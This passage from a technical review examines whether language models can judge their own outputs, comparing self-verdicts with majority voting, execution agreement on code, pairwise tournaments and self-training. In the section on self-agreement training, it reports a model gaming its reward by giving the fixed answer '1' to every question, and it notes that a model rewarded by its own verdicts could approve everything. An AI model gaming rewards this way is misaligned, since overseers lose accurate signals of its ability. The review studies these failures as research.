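Research on safety bears more directly than research on mathematics on whether a model recognises what its developer intended. Tan and colleagues trained a 1.4B Llama model to continue text safely, even when the text was already unsafe. During training, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rated the continuations for safety and quality, and the small model learned to prefer the higher-rated ones and to imitate the larger model's safety critiques.

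At test time, the model wrote eight continuations of each passage and judged each one eight times. gpt-oss-120b then graded the continuation with the best score. The table shows the share of safe continuations across five test sets, and on the hardest one alone, the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

| How the continuation was picked | All five sets | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 94.6% | 69.5% |
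| One random sample | 95.6% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts of the judge used in training | 97.0% | 76.5% |
| The model's own verdicts | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Verdicts of gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 97.0% |

Using the model's own verdicts to select continuations raised the safe share from 94.6% with greedy decoding to 98.2%. Compared with one random sample, selection cut the unsafe share by more than half, from 4.4% to 1.8%. Most of the overall improvement in safety came earlier, from training the model to write safer text, which raised the safe share with greedy decoding from 76.9% to 94.6%. The selected continuations also did better than greedy ones in comparisons of general quality, so selection did not improve safety by lowering quality.

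So the model sometimes wrote text that violated the standard it had learned, but could identify the violation afterwards. It also chose better than the judge that had taught it. Imitating many critiques may have averaged out some of that judge's mistakes, though Tan and colleagues do not test this.

The bottom row is only a rough upper limit, because gpt-oss-120b both selected and graded the continuations, and its verdicts were not perfectly consistent. On ToxiGen, one of the five sets, continuations chosen by the small model scored 99.1%, above the 98.3% for those chosen by gpt-oss-120b.

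A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody measured the gain from choosing by agreement. Counting identical answers doesn't work on free text, but minimum Bayes risk decoding could have picked the most typical of the eight continuations. About 96% of continuations were safe, so an unsafe one would often have been atypical. The 2.6 points are therefore the total gain from selection, and an unknown part of that gain might have been available without any verdicts.

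### Does training reveal judgment or install it?

Every method in this section used labels or critiques from outside the model. Training may therefore have given the model the ability to judge its answers, or it may only have taught the model to report what it could already tell. The model's verdicts after training are evidence about its earlier abilities only in the second case.

Tan and colleagues provide a useful comparison in a further experiment with Qwen3-4B. This model ends its critique with a number c between 0 and 1, its confidence that the answer is right. Its reward is

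1 − (c − r)²

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy is to state the true probability. For an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, saying 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while saying 1 earns 0.70.

The table compares this model with the original Qwen3-4B and with a version trained only to solve problems. The second column shows how often a randomly chosen correct solution received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. The other columns show average accuracy on the same five benchmarks.

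| Training | Correct solution ranked higher | One sample | Top-scored solution | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 70.4% | 70.6% | 83.8% |
| Solving only | 61% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 89.3% |
| Solving and judging | 84% | 79.1% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 87.6% |

The original model already had some ability to judge, and training only on solving seems to have weakened it. Training on judging raised the ranking figure to 84%. Choosing the top-scored solution then closed 34% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage, compared with 14% for the original model. However, the gain over majority voting rose only from 0.2 to 0.5 points.

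The ranking figure improved much more than selection because it compares solutions to different questions. On AMC23 it reached 99.3%, but two of the 40 problems accounted for 16 of the 24 wrong solutions, and the model never solved either. Low confidence on those two problems raises the figure without helping the model choose an answer. Low confidence is more useful for deciding when not to answer. When the model declined every question on which its best solution had a confidence below 0.75, it answered 85.8% of the rest correctly.

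Two results suggest that the training brought out an ability the model already had. The judging practice covered only mathematics, but the ranking figure on GPQA Diamond's science questions rose from 58% to 76%. The model also gave low confidence to its answers to unanswerable questions, which it had never seen in training. In one example, nine of Haley's trees died in a typhoon and the question was how many more died than survived, with no total given. The model answered 9, then pointed out the missing total and put its confidence at 0.1. Its reasoning before the answer had already mentioned the missing total, so it had the relevant information when it answered, and it probably gave a number anyway because of the pressure to produce an answer.

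Training seems more likely to have given the 1.4B safety model its ability to judge than to have brought out an ability it already had. Tan and colleagues trained one version to write safer text without imitating the judge's critiques. Using its own verdicts, this version picked a safe continuation for the unsafe XSTest prompts 47.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for a random pick. The version that also learned to imitate the critiques picked a safe continuation 73.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a random pick. Some of this difference may come from learning the verdict format, since the original model produced no readable verdicts.

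Tan and colleagues also report that the safety model's verdicts agreed with the training judge's on 89% of the preferred continuations within about 100 training steps. This is weak evidence that the model could already judge safety before training, because the judge called more than 95% of those continuations safe, so a model that always said "safe" would have agreed more often. The model's accuracy of about 86% on a balanced set is better evidence that it learned to tell safe text from unsafe text, though it doesn't show how quickly.

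Training a model to write solutions can also help or harm its ability to judge them, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues found that adding correct solutions to a verifier's training data improved its verdicts, and that adding critiques improved its solutions, which suggests that the two skills draw on shared knowledge. But adding too many solutions made the verdicts worse. In experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, the verifier became much better at choosing solutions within 2,000 training updates but worse at writing them. Such a verifier may have learned to recognise typical errors without understanding the problems any better.

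## Code and agent tasks, where answers cannot simply be counted

Majority voting needs final answers that match, and computer programs rarely do. Two correct functions may use different variable names or algorithms, and two agents (models that carry out a task by running commands and editing files) may reach the same result by different routes. Many studies of these tasks therefore compare self-judgment with a single sample and do not measure agreement between samples.

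Leaving out the majority vote can make a model's verdicts look more valuable than they are. Had Tan and colleagues done so, their model's verdicts would have seemed about four times as valuable on MATH-500. The same could be true of many results on code. This is harder to check, but researchers can do it by comparing what programs do instead of how they are written.

### Running programs and comparing their outputs

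A computer can run every candidate program on the same inputs, even when nobody knows the correct outputs. AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system that sampled up to a million programs per problem, grouped programs that produced the same outputs. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) introduced MBR-exec, a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding that measures how similar programs are by running them. In a common version, a program scores one point for each other program that gives the same output on an input, and the points add up over all inputs.

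Suppose a model writes five programs that should each return the largest number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty.

| Program | Output for [3, 8, 5] | Output for [−4, −2] | Output for [ ] | MBR-exec score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, keeps the largest number so far | 8 | −2 | 0 | 9 |
| B, sorts the list and takes the last number | 8 | −2 | 0 | 9 |
| C, like A but with no case for an empty list | 8 | −2 | error | 6 |
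| D, like A but starts from 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| E, takes the last number without sorting | 5 | −2 | 0 | 6 |

Only A and B are correct. A vote on the text would give each program one vote, but grouping programs that match on all three outputs puts A and B in the only group of two. MBR-exec also scores them highest, with 9 points each to the others' 6. Without B, each of the other four programs would be in a group of one, so grouping would produce a tie. MBR-exec would still select A, by 6 points to 4, because each wrong program fails on a different input.

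The inputs have to expose the differences between programs. With only the first list, programs A to D would look identical, and either rule might return a wrong one.

Both rules involve running the programs and counting to find the most common behaviour, so neither uses a verdict. A model may write the inputs, which takes some knowledge of where programs tend to fail, but it doesn't need to know the correct outputs.

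CodeT, another method from 2022, does rely on that knowledge. The model writes complete tests, each with an input and its expected output, and CodeT checks which programs pass which tests. Suppose one test repeats program D's mistake, giving 0 as the expected output for [−4, −2]. D then passes all three tests, while A and B pass the same two, so counting tests alone would select D. CodeT also counts how many programs pass the same tests. If a group's score is the number of programs times the number of tests they pass, A and B score 2 × 2 = 4 and D scores 1 × 3 = 3, so the agreement between A and B outweighs the incorrect test.

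### How much execution agreement adds

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in S*, tested a vote of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. Twelve models each wrote 16 programs per problem, GPT-4o mini wrote the inputs, and the vote returned a random program from the largest group. All twelve models were more accurate with the vote than with a single program, by 1.3 to 11.1 points and by 6.3 on average.

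Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, found a similar gain on a later version of the benchmark. They drew 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and selected one by agreement, using much the same scoring rule as MBR-exec. Single-sample accuracy was 30.8%, selection by agreement raised it to 41.2%, and coverage was 48.9%. Agreement therefore provided 10.4 of the 18.1 points available, leaving at most 7.7 for verdicts to recover. The inputs came from the benchmark's own tests, with the expected outputs removed, so they were probably better than inputs a model would write.

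Launer and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the most common outputs. Single-sample accuracy rose to 36.9%, but coverage fell to 45.0% and the accuracy of the vote hardly changed, at 40.5%. Training seems to have given single samples some of the accuracy that had previously required voting, without enabling the model to solve more problems.

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) report much larger gains, of 19 to 52 points over majority voting, but these come from a weak baseline. They tested three Gemini models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python exercises, with 50 programs per problem. Their majority vote discarded any program that crashed on any of 50 model-written inputs. The function was never meant to accept some of those inputs, so correct programs crashed too, and sometimes no program was left. Taking the first valid program was right 91% to 97%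 of the time. The best execution-based rule changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.4 points relative to taking the first valid program, across 18 settings.

There was little left to gain, because most of the 50 programs usually behaved identically. The three execution-based rules, including MBR-exec, did not differ significantly in any setting. Jiang and colleagues also tried comparing program text after standardising variable names, but in the three settings where they tested it, this was no better than taking the first valid program.

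The choice of inputs had a larger effect than the choice of rule. On 142 HumanEval+ problems, grouping by output gave these results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Source of the inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model lists types of input, then writes examples of each | 97.2% |
| Model writes inputs directly | 95.8% |
| Random values | 89.4% |
| Only the examples in the problem | 86.6% |

The last two figures look worse than taking a single program, and poor inputs alone should not cause that. The procedure returned the shortest program in the winning group, so with weak inputs it probably selected short programs that left out special cases.

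Like an ordinary vote, execution agreement fails when the correct behaviour is among the samples but is not the most common one. Across the 18 settings, Jiang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which grouping by output missed a correct program in the batch. These cases involved only 52 different problems, and greedy decoding was correct in 88 of the cases.

Checking for this kind of agreement takes little extra time, so a study saves little by leaving it out as a control. Running 50 programs on 50 inputs apiece took 10 to 30 seconds per problem, compared with 90 to 700 seconds for the model's own work.

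### Solutions judged in pairs by their own author

In *V1*, Singh and colleagues have the model that wrote the programs compare them in pairs without seeing their outputs. Each program's score is the weighted win rate described earlier, in which wider margins count for more. A program that wins one comparison by 9 to 2 and loses another by 6 to 5 scores (7/9) / (7/9 + 1/9) = 0.875, compared with an ordinary win rate of 0.5.

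In the first phase of the tournament, every program meets at least two opponents, so that one unlucky pairing doesn't decide its rank. The second phase follows the Swiss system used in chess. It pairs each program with a close rival up to eight places below it, preferring pairs that have not met. With 16 programs, there are 120 possible pairs, and the largest budget was 48 comparisons.

The gains over a single sample were large on difficult problems. GPT-OSS-20B went from 40.2% to 63.9% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench-v6 and gained 15.4 points on the medium ones. Its accuracy on easy problems was already 99.3%. Pairwise judging also beat pointwise judging on LiveCodeBench-v5, by 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On CodeContests, another set of competition problems, pairwise judging raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for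 Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The task in SWE-bench Lite is to fix 300 real faults reported in Python software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate patches for each fault, then judged them using only the fault report and the changed lines. The first patch resolved 26.3% of the faults, pointwise selection 28.3% and pairwise selection 33.3%.

Some of the advantage of pairwise judging probably comes from breaking ties. In one programming problem, pointwise judging gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score of 10. In the five SWE-bench examples that Singh and colleagues print, the pointwise rankings mostly follow the order in which the candidates are listed, as they would if many scores were equal. The first patch wins in three of the five. Averaging several pointwise scores for each candidate would break more of these ties. But when Singh and colleagues gave pointwise judging a larger budget, they used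 it to write and score 32 programs instead of scoring 16 repeatedly.

The examples also show how much running the programs could have helped. On one problem, pointwise judging chose a program that exceeded the time limit, which a test with a large input would have revealed. In one SWE-bench case, it chose a patch with an indentation error that would have prevented Python from loading the file. Pairwise judging chose a correct solution in both cases, but running the code could have ruled out the wrong one without any judging.

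A third example is better evidence of judgment. Only one of 16 programs was correct, so it would have received a single vote in a count of matching outputs. Pointwise judging gave it 8 out of 10 and gave a wrong program 10, but the correct program won every pairwise comparison. Pairwise judging can also choose the wrong answer. For a bug in the web framework Django, it rejected a short, correct patch in favor of a longer one that looked more thorough but broke something else.

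### Writing a new answer from several old ones

Singh and colleagues also compare their tournament with recursive self-aggregation, a method introduced in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The model starts with a population of, for example, 16 solutions. It fills each place in the next population by reading four randomly chosen solutions and writing an improved one. After about ten rounds, the procedure returns a random member of the final population. A majority vote could choose the final answer instead, but Venkatraman and colleagues left it out to test the method without a selection step.

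This method does not fit the division into vote gain and verdict gain. The model may use the agreement among three of four solutions, find an error in one, or combine correct steps from several wrong solutions. It can also write a correct answer when the first batch contained none, so the coverage of that batch is no longer an upper limit on accuracy. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The answers are grids that a program can compare, so agreement could account for part of this gain.

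On LiveCodeBench-v6, the pairwise tournament reached 76% with 16 programs and 48 comparisons, a total of 64 model calls. Recursive self-aggregation never scored that high, and running it for ten rounds with 16 solutions takes about 160 calls.

Singh and colleagues found that coverage fell steadily with each round, so the method was discarding correct solutions. Repeated majority voting would have a similar effect, since it replaces rare answers with common ones. This hints that the method relies partly on agreement, but a model that misjudged unusual solutions would produce the same pattern.

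Pairwise judging can also be combined with recursive self-aggregation. On AIME 2025, Singh and colleagues used pairwise judging after every second round to keep the best eight of 16 solutions. Accuracy reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Recursive self-aggregation alone took longer to reach a similar level.

### Mathematics results without a vote

Singh and colleagues leave out majority voting because it applies only where answers are objective, "such as math". That is a fair reason to omit an ordinary vote on code, but not on the math benchmarks AIME and HMMT, where final answers are easy to count. Without a vote to compare against, their results on those benchmarks can't show whether pairwise judging does better.

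A later re-test has the same gap. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, compared the tournament with their own method, described below.

| How the answer was picked | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Pointwise judging | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Pairwise tournament from *V1* | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| Method of Kwok and colleagues | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

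The tournament scored 14.5 points higher than a single sample on AIME. Voting alone produced a gain of that size for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 in tests by Zhuang and colleagues. Most of the tournament's improvement could therefore have come from counting answers, though the models and problems differ, and the verdicts may also have helped.

The re-test also found a smaller advantage for pairwise over pointwise judging on SWE-bench Lite, at 1.3 points instead of 5.0. The 1.3-point advantage amounts to about four of the 300 faults.

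### Execution and verdicts on the same programs

Launer and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing their agreement rule against GenCluster, which also groups programs by output but then has a language model compare the groups in a tournament. GenCluster had earlier reached gold-medal performance on International Olympiad in Informatics problems. With 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench-v6 from 37.7% to 52.7%.

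The agreement rule did as well or better without a judge, so the gain from the language model's verdicts was about zero or negative. The verdicts appear to contribute to a 15-point gain only when the comparison is with a single sample. Some of those 15 points may come from avoiding unfinished programs rather than recognising good ones. The model had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and any rule that avoids programs cut off by that limit would improve on a random sample.

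Li and colleagues found a small benefit from judgment in a different comparison. Each model wrote eight programs per problem and revised them using the example tests in the problem statement. All four selection methods first discarded programs that failed those tests.

| How the program was picked | Qwen-Coder-7B | Qwen-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from those that passed | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
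| Most model-written tests passed | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Judge compares the code | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares code and outputs | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 57.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that model-written tests didn't help, but the 53.1% average they report for those tests doesn't match the four entries in its row. The correct average is 1.5 points above random choice, nearly the same as the 1.9-point gain from a judge that only read the code.

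In the last row, GPT-4o mini wrote inputs meant to make two programs behave differently, a computer ran both programs, and the model used the real outputs to choose between them. This added another 1.8 points. Judgment and execution contributed about equally to the total gain of 3.7 points, if judgment is credited first. The split is rough, because each experiment ran only once and the paper does not name the judge that read the code alone. For three of the four solvers, the judge in the last row was also a different model from the solver. The comparison does not include a vote over program outputs, so it does not measure how much the judge's verdicts would add to such a vote.

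### Choosing among agent runs

Agent runs are harder still to compare, because a run may contain hundreds of commands and end in a changed file system instead of an answer. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among runs by other models. It read two complete runs at a time and rated each on a 20-level scale. They did not take the single rating the judge wrote. They used its expected rating:

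expected rating = Σ p(s) · s

where p(s) is the probability the judge gave to rating s. A judge that gives a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1 has an expected rating of 4.9. If the probabilities for another run are 0.6 and 0.4, its expected rating is 4.6. Reading off the most likely rating would produce a tie at 5.

When Gemini gave ordinary ratings once per pair, 26.7% of comparisons ended in ties, and using expected ratings removed them all. Kwok and colleagues also averaged ratings over eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the run met the requirements, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors.

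On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time. The attempt the judge chose succeeded on 86.5% of tasks, a gain of three tasks. Coverage, the share of tasks where at least one attempt succeeded, was 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices resolved 78.2% of 500 faults, while the three models averaged 76.1%. Always taking Claude's patch would have resolved 76.8%, so the judge's advantage over Claude alone was 1.4 points, or seven faults.

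These verdicts came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude can judge its own runs. But they suggest that a judge can help without being better at the task, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and probably weaker than GPT-5.5.

In another test, with 20 runs per task, selection made a much larger difference. A single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. The tournament from *V1* reached 65.6% with three comparisons per candidate, and comparing every pair reached 67.4%. Using some form of selection mattered far more than the design of the tournament. Kwok and colleagues did not test selection by agreement.

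For some agent tasks, a vote could have replaced the judge. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. The unsuccessful agent stopped waiting and tested on a modified copy of the database. Gemini identified this flaw from the log, so its verdict rested partly on the recorded results of the agent's commands. Running all the candidate queries on the real database and grouping them by result would have provided a vote.

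Kwok and colleagues also applied their method to single steps on TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated several possible next actions, and a judge, probably the same model, chose one. Success rose from 48.7% with one candidate action to 55.7% with nine. The actions are often short commands, and several candidates may be identical, so choosing the most frequent one would be an easy comparison to add.

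## Whether agreement and judgment can be separated

The split into vote gain and verdict gain treats agreement and judgment as distinct. Some researchers instead regard majority voting as one way a model can verify its own answers. An opposite worry is that a model's verdicts mostly reflect how often it gives each answer.

### Two definitions of the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap through scores. A verifier scores every output, a rule turns the scores into weights, and

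gap = accuracy of the weighted outputs − accuracy of the unweighted outputs

They mostly give a weight of 1 to outputs that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest, so the gap is the accuracy a model gains by discarding the answers it rates poorly. In their experiments, a model produces every score by assessing answers. It gives a probability to the word "Correct", writes a short check that ends in a verdict or a mark out of 10, or compares answers in a knockout tournament.

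Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define a verifier more widely, as any function that takes a batch of candidates and returns one of them. A positive gap exists whenever the returned answer is right more often than a single sample. They use majority voting, which fits this definition, and write that a positive gap indicates "greater proficiency in recognizing correct solutions" than in generating them. By that standard, the 15-point vote gain in the two-question example would be recognition, although a program produced it by counting answers.

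The two definitions are more similar than they seem, because the first allows a score from any source, including the model's own probability. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025), Huang and colleagues use the probability of the whole text as the score. They call the result sharpening, because it concentrates probability on outputs the model already favoured.

A simplified version works on final answers. If an answer has probability p and its weight is also p, then

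new probability = p² / Σ p²

where the sum runs over all answers. On question 1 of the earlier example, the correct answer rises from 40% to 64%, and to 93% if the model repeats the step with its new probabilities. On question 2, it falls from 30% to 26% and then to 11%. Further rounds approach 100% and 0%, as voting does when the number of samples grows. The first round alone raises average accuracy from 35% to 45%, which is a 10-point gap under the definition of Song and colleagues, although the model has not assessed any answer.

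Sharpening whole texts can give a different result, because the most probable text may not contain the most probable answer. Still, the example shows that the results in *Mind the Gap* exclude agreement because of the scores it uses, not because of the definition.

### Is a vote a kind of verification?

There is a reasonable case for treating agreement as a form of self-judgment. Vote counts come entirely from the model, carry information about which answers are right, and can be used to select an answer or supply a training signal, as a verdict can. A verdict is also another output of the same network, so it isn't obvious why it should have a special status.

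The main reply is that majority voting doesn't assess the content of any answer. If a program replaced each distinct answer with an arbitrary symbol, so that every 12 became a triangle and every 15 a square, the vote would still select the same group of samples, because matching answers would still match. A model shown only the symbols couldn't judge the answers, because it needs their content to assess them.

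Part of this dispute is about words, but it matters whenever someone takes a positive gap as evidence that a model recognises correct answers.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Shafayat and colleagues tested how well agreement works as a training signal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one, without using the true answers.

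At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. When the training problems came from MATH or old AIME papers, it worked about as well as training on true answers. When they came from DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around three quarters of the final level that true answers produced, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was answering 1 to every question, surrounded by incoherent text.

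The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. A solution earns the full reward if it agrees with the others, so a model that gives one fixed answer to every question earns as much as a model that is always right. Giving a fixed answer is probably easier to learn when the problems are hard.

The collapse shows that a model's answers can agree without being correct. It is weaker evidence that voting and judgment differ, because much of the problem came from letting the majority answers used as labels change with the model. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on stored majority answers from the original model, training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, although these labels were votes too. With stored labels, a model that always answers 1 earns a reward only on questions where the original majority was also 1. Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented the collapse,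 at least over three passes through the data.

Training on self-verdicts has similar weaknesses. If a model's reward were its own current verdict, it could get the maximum reward by approving everything. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on answers the models themselves had approved. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and coverage with many samples fell, probably because the models had settled on wrong answers that they kept approving. Coverage did not fall in the same way when the researchers filtered answers using true labels.

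The remaining difference is that a judge that stays fixed during training could reject a page of gibberish ending in 1, while a program that counts the model's current answers could not, however reliable it was.

### Verdicts as hidden votes

A judge that solves the problem again and approves any solution matching its result may in effect be voting again. If its new attempts resemble the original ones, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time will be approved about 40% of the time.

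Such a judge could still produce a positive verdict gain, because judging eight solutions eight times each would involve 64 new attempts at the problem. In the two-question example, voting over 40 samples instead of 8 raised average accuracy from 45% to 52%, so a larger vote could account for several points of gain that appear to come from judgment.

The transcripts printed by Tan and colleagues include this behaviour as well as real checking. One solution gave x = √3/3 for the equation

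sin(tan⁻¹ x + cot⁻¹(1/x)) = 1/3

The model put the value back into the equation and correctly rejected it, since the left side comes to about 0.87. Another problem asked for the remainder when a polynomial is divided by x + 2. The model recalculated the value at x = −2 the same way the solution had, got the same wrong answer of 13, and approved the solution. On a GPQA question, it simply stated that the right option was D and rejected a correct solution that had chosen A.

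These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each pattern is. Tan and colleagues found the verdicts most reliable when the model checked an answer instead of deriving it again. They also point out that a better solver isn't necessarily a better judge, because a judge that follows the solver's reasoning can repeat its mistake.

Averaging several verdicts is itself a vote, which seems to blur the distinction between agreement and judgment further. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) count verdicts as votes in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They had models solve puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and then judge each solution several times. They labelled a solution good if the share of approvals reached a threshold such as 60%, labelled it bad if the share of rejections did, and dropped the rest. Raising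 the threshold made these labels more accurate. One round of training on the labelled solutions raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% for one round with true labels.

Averaging these verdicts doesn't turn judgment into agreement between answers, however, because in each vote the model reads one particular solution and judges whether it is right. An answer that appears once in 200 samples can therefore receive unanimous approval, even though it can't win a majority vote among the answers.

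Taking a majority over a judge's repeated verdicts shares one limit with ordinary voting, since it removes random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-20b on checking the steps of difficult proofs. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. Taking a majority over 4 to 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than using one. Letting the model reason for longer raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9.

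### Tests that tell them apart

The simplest precaution is to hide the vote counts from the judge, as in the structured check from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. Judging solutions one at a time also hides the counts, although the judge can still solve the problem again.

Questions on which most samples are wrong are more revealing, because a judge that was merely voting again would favour the common mistake. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved one AIME problem only once in 200 attempts, yet its verdicts strongly favoured that correct solution. It also scored the most common wrong answer below a much rarer one, which a second vote would not do.

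On questions where the majority is wrong, almost any rule that departs from it will look good, so verdicts in this test should beat a random pick, not just the majority vote. For question 2 of the earlier example, a random pick is right 30% of the time, while a vote over very many samples is never right. Losses on the other questions also need to be counted, since they cancelled most of the gain when the inverse reasoning model judged GSM8K solutions.

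A third test is to spend the same computing power on extra votes instead of on checks. If the verdicts are only repeated attempts at the problem, an equal number of new samples should do about as well. The new samples should be as long and careful as the checks, or the benefit of solving more carefully could look like a benefit of judging. The tests of prompted verifiers by Singhi and colleagues partly met these conditions, but the verifiers' gains over voting were very small.

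### From a verdict gain to better judgment

If an accuracy gain from the model's verdicts passes all these tests, the verdicts contain information that the vote count lacks. The model may still be no more accurate at judging answers than at producing them.

Suppose a model's single-sample accuracy is 80% on 1,000 questions, and its votes end in a tie between one right and one wrong answer on 100 of them. The model then acts as a judge, only to break these ties, and it approves 55% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones. Breaking the ties at random gets 50 of the 100 questions right. Using the judge gets 55 right, so the verdict gain is half a percentage point over all 1,000 questions.

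Suppose the same judge grades one answer to each of the 1,000 questions. Its grades would be correct for about 550 of them, whereas approving every answer would be correct for 800. This model is a poor judge and a fairly good solver, yet its verdict gain is positive because even very weak evidence is useful in a tie.

Overturning a clear majority requires much stronger evidence, so gains from doing so are better evidence of the judge's ability. But to show that a model judges better than it answers, researchers have to measure both abilities on a comparable scale. This is difficult because guessing is right half the time when accepting or rejecting answers from a balanced set, but almost never when producing a number. A model that gets 60% of such verdicts and 50% of its own answers right therefore isn't clearly better at judging than at answering.

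### Comparisons across model sizes and tasks

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The table shows four Qwen2 models on GSM8K, Natural Questions (a set of factual questions), and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy is for a single sample, and the gaps are in percentage points.

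| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Gap | Natural Questions accuracy | Gap | Sudoku accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | +0.6 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | +2.8 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4% | +2.0 | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7% | +2.1 | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

The models wrote out their checks for GSM8K and Sudoku. For Natural Questions, the score was the probability of the word "Correct".

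The GSM8K gap does not grow steadily with size, partly because larger models make fewer mistakes. Song and colleagues therefore also divide each question's gap by the room left for improvement. This relative gap rises from 1.6% for the smallest Qwen2 model to 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% for the three larger ones. In the Qwen1.5 family, however, it falls from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B, although they describe the increase as monotonic.

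They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, which is too strong. When they kept the 30% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct", the gap was 4.6 points for Qwen2-0.5B and 2.3 for Llama-2-7B.

Other experiments varied the generator and the verifier separately. The gap grew as the verifier became more capable, but shrank as the generator improved, because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect.

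None of these figures is reported with a majority vote for comparison. The GSM8K gaps are smaller than many gains from voting on the same questions, such as the 9.2 points for Mirzaei's 1.5B model, so selecting by these verdicts might well have done worse than majority voting. The 17-point gap on Sudoku is more impressive because it almost triples the model's accuracy. But the correct grid would still appear about 11 times in 128 samples on average, so if the wrong grids mostly differed from one another, a vote could have found many of the same solutions.

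Sudoku also shows that a task that is easy to check in principle can still be hard for a model to check. The gap was 5.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.2 for Qwen1.5-72B, but slightly negative for the 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### Checking proofs step by step

Proofs rarely have a final answer to count, so verdicts on correctness matter more for them. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps and found 58% correct. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions.

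For all three models, the share of steps judged correctly was usually higher than the share written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. The comparison sets a low bar, though. If s is the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps the judge accepts, and r the share of wrong steps it rejects, then

share judged correctly = a·s + r·(1 − s)

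A judge that accepts everything has a = 1 and r = 0, so it scores s, the share of steps written correctly. A judge scores higher than s if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B, which judged the same 200 solutions, show how little this requires. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only about 10% of wrong ones. It would still have judged 61% of all steps correctly, compared with 58% if it had accepted every step.

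The marking scheme may widen the difference. A step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so noticing one early error can lead a judge to mark several later steps correctly. Finding the first error is a stricter test. Averaged over flawed and flawless solutions, GPT-5 was right 71% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4 53%. Those figures cover solutions by all three models, not only the judge's own.

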